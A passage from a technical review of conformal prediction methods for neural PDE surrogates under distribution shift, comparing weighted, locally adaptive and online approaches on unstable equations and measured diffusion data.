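A user who knows how the distribution of inputs has changed can correct for the change by weighting the calibration cases. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. It requires the relation between input and output to stay the same. An equation whose coefficients do not change with time meets this condition, since a given state always leads to the same next state.

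The weight of an input x is its density at the new time divided by its density at the calibration time. The threshold is the weighted 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores, with the new case's weight placed at infinity because its score is unknown. If that weight exceeds a fraction α of the total weight, the threshold is infinite.

Suppose α = 0.1, 80 of 100 calibration rods started cold and 20 hot, and half of the future rods will start hot. Each hot rod gets a weight of 2.5 and each cold rod 0.625, for a total of 100. A new hot rod adds 2.5, which is 2.4% of the new total. This is less than α, so its band is finite. If only one calibration rod had started hot, there would be too little evidence about the surrogate's errors on hot rods. That rod's weight would be 50 and the others' about 0.5, so a new hot rod would have a third of the total weight. This is more than α, so its band would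 be infinite.

The density ratio is usually unknown, but Stiller and colleagues identify a case where it has a formula. A standard numerical scheme turns a linear equation into a rule of the form next state = A × current state + b. If the starting state is normally distributed, so is every later state, and its mean and covariance follow from A and b. The weights are then exact, and coverage is at least 1 − α at each future time. The same argument works for other families that linear maps preserve, such as the heavy-tailed Cauchy distributions.

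Someone who knows A and b can compute the next state directly without a surrogate, so the method matters more for measured systems, where the user has to estimate the mean and covariance. Estimating them requires a sample of states from the new time, but not the states that follow them. Estimation errors weaken the guarantee. Stiller and colleagues construct a robust version that uses the worst case over a confidence region and has coverage of at least 1 − α − η, where η is the chance that the region does not contain the true values. They consider this version intractable in practice.

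Here, fine grids lead to infinite bands rather than lost coverage. In the drift example with independent values, a shift of 0.1 and 500 calibration functions, the weights imply that the share of new functions with infinite bands reaches half at a grid size somewhere between 400 and 800 points. Stiller and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating on a coarser grid or on the part of the domain that matters, such as the lake depths where certain fish live, while the surrogate can still predict on the full grid.

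A grid guarantee can be extended to the continuous solution if the user has a bound ε on the distance between the solution and the interpolated grid values. The enlarged set contains every function within ε of an interpolated member of the grid set, and it covers the continuous solution whenever the grid set covers the grid solution. Like the Sobolev allowance for unseen frequencies, ε is an additive margin that usually depends on an unknown constant. A function-space guarantee is therefore still possible, although the singularity theorem rules out one way of obtaining it.

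### Borrowing from similar inputs

*Locally Adaptive Conformal Inference for Operator Models* (Harris and Liu) replaces exchangeability with a weaker condition, local exchangeability. Errors are locally exchangeable if swapping two of them changes their joint distribution by no more than a chosen measure of the distance between their inputs. Two errors may then differ slightly in distribution if their inputs are similar, and a lot if they are not.

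The method projects each calibration error function onto many random directions, which gives one number per direction. In each direction, it measures how central an error is among the others, giving more weight to errors whose inputs resemble the new input. An error that exceeds 95% of the others by weight has a centrality of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The score is the lowest centrality over all directions, so an error function that is unusual in even one direction gets a low score. The prediction set contains the candidate functions whose errors have high enough scores.

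Harris and Liu bound the loss of coverage by twice the average distance between the new input and the calibration inputs. The average counts all calibration inputs equally, even those that the local weights ignore. If half of them are at distance 0.02 and half at 0.5, the bound is 52 percentage points. For a forecast beyond the calibration period, every calibration input may be far away. Stiller and colleagues also object that users, who do not know the distribution of the errors, cannot check the condition.

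### Guarantees on average over time

Another approach adjusts the band as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α by a running value αₜ. After each prediction they update it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next set, and a hit narrows it slightly. When αₜ falls below zero the set contains everything, so it cannot miss and αₜ has to rise again. The running value therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates then shows that the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

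(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

The bound on the gap between the miss rate and its target holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. At α = 0.1 and the paper's step size of 0.005, the bound is 181/T. Guaranteeing a miss rate within 10 percentage points of the target therefore takes 1,810 steps, or about seven years of trading days in the paper's stock-market application. After 20 steps the bound is still above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A step size of 0.9 would give the 10-point guarantee in 20 steps, but a miss on the first step would then make the next eight sets infinite.

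The method needs the true outcome after every prediction, so it suits a daily power forecast better than a simulation of a part not yet built. Its guarantee also allows misses to cluster. A sequence that covers for 90 days and misses for the next ten has 90% coverage, although the ten misses may all come during a heatwave, when the forecast mattered most. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later version, DtACI, which adapts to the size of the shift and has bounds on coverage over shorter periods. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), shrinking the step size at a suitable rate makes the threshold converge to the correct quantile when the data turn out to be independent and identically distributed, and the long-run guarantee still holds for bounded scores.

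### Tests on unstable equations

Stiller and colleagues compared these methods on the linear equation ∂u/∂t = a ∂²u/∂x² + b ∂u/∂x + cu. They chose negative values of a, which make heat conduction run backwards and small irregularities grow. A Fourier neural operator predicted one time step ahead on 48 grid points. They calibrated on 5,000 trajectories, tested on 1,000 and measured whole-function coverage.

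In the harder task, they calibrated once at the start. The table shows coverage 20 steps later for b = 0 and a target of 90%. The "learned weights" come from a classifier trained to tell early states from late ones, and the "Gaussian weights" are computed from the estimated means and covariances.

| a | c | Supremum band | Local method | Learned weights | Gaussian weights | Infinite bands, Gaussian weights |
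|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | −0.5 | 98% | 100% | 91% | 90% | 0% |
| −0.005 | 0 | 90% | 75% | 88% | 93% | 11% |
| −0.005 | 0.5 | 70% | 13% | 82% | 100% | over 99% |
| −0.01 | −0.5 | 97% | 42% | 84% | 98% | 79% |
| −0.01 | 0 | 76% | 1% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| −0.01 | 0.5 | 9% | 0% | 52% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth row is the clearest case of coverage surviving a large shift. The states had changed so much that 79% of the weighted bands were infinite, yet the plain supremum band, calibrated 20 steps earlier, still had 97% coverage. In the last row, the same plain band had only 9% coverage, and a user would have had no warning. Stiller and colleagues argue that in safety-critical uses an infinite band is at least an honest answer, but infinite bands always contain the solution, so their 100% coverage is no achievement. About 90% of the finite bands in the fourth row contained the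 solution.

In the easier task, the bands were recalibrated at every step using the previous step. With a = −0.01, b = −0.5 and c = 0.5, the plain band covered only 59% at the twentieth step, because the errors were growing by about a quarter per step and each threshold was one step out of date. DtACI covered 32%, but it had far too few steps to adapt. The Gaussian weights gave 93% coverage, but 12% of the bands were infinite.

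Stiller and colleagues report that only the Gaussian weights consistently reach the target, but their tables contain exceptions. With a = −0.005, b = −0.5 and c = 0.5 in the recalibrated task, the Gaussian weights covered 86% at the last step, four points below the target, and the plain band covered 88%. With 1,000 test functions, the four-point shortfall is unlikely to be chance, and errors in the estimated covariance are a plausible cause. Coverage also fell below the target in a separate test with few calibration samples for the number of grid points.

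The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear equations. With a cubic term added, the method still reached the target coverage for c = 0.5. For c = 3 and a strong cubic term, the solutions settled into two separate groups that no single normal distribution describes, and coverage fell to about 50%.

### Three measured systems

The real data come from heat or dye spreading through a material. In all three cases, the researchers reversed time, so the surrogate had to infer an earlier state from a later one, a problem as unstable as backward heat conduction.

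- **Heated plates.** Cameras recorded the cooling of metal plates after a flash of heat. The researchers cut 13 plates into patches of 10 × 10 pixels and treated the patches as separate cases. Only the Gaussian weights kept their coverage over time.
- **Lake Maggiore.** Sensors measured the water temperature at night. The researchers calibrated on 50 nights in early spring, tested on 14 in late spring, and used three of the seven depths. The Gaussian weights held the target at almost every step, and so did the local method.
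- **Bleached dye.** A laser bleaches a spot in a fluorescent solution, and dye from the surroundings diffuses back. From 20 experiments, the researchers used nine pixels around the centre of each spot. Only the Gaussian weights reached the target with finite bands at every step.

These tests are small. With 14 nights, measured coverage can change only in steps of 7 percentage points, and its standard deviation is about 8 points. The plate and dye experiments used the same trajectories for calibration and testing, at different times, which the theory does not allow. Patches from one plate are also not independent. The results show that the method can work with estimated weights and a few grid points, but they cannot distinguish 90% coverage from 80%.

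### A fixed threshold as a warning

A surrogate that forecasts many steps ahead usually takes its own output as the next input. Its errors then accumulate, and its inputs move away from the states on which it was calibrated. Millard and colleagues keep the threshold from the first step and treat any later violation as a sign that the forecast has degraded.

They tested this on the Navier–Stokes equations with an ensemble of random forecasts. Calibration at α = 0.1 gave a threshold of 0.023 for the relative error. At each step they compared this threshold with the error of the ensemble's mean and measured "internal agreement", the share of ensemble members within 0.023 of that mean.

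| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| Internal agreement | 98% | 98% | 92% | 69% | 36% | 20% | 14% | 11% |

The error first exceeded the threshold at step 6. Calculating the error requires the true solution, which a forecaster does not have, but internal agreement can be calculated from the ensemble alone. Agreement had already dropped to 69% at step 4 and 36% at step 5, so it gave an early warning in this experiment. Like any measure of disagreement, it misses errors that all members share. A single error above the threshold is weak evidence of drift, because at α = 0.1 one forecast in ten exceeds the threshold even when nothing has changed.

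Millard and colleagues do not claim coverage for the later steps. But they had reference solutions for all eight steps, so they could have kept the guarantee by calibrating each step separately on forecasts from many starting states, as Gopakumar and colleagues did for weather prediction.
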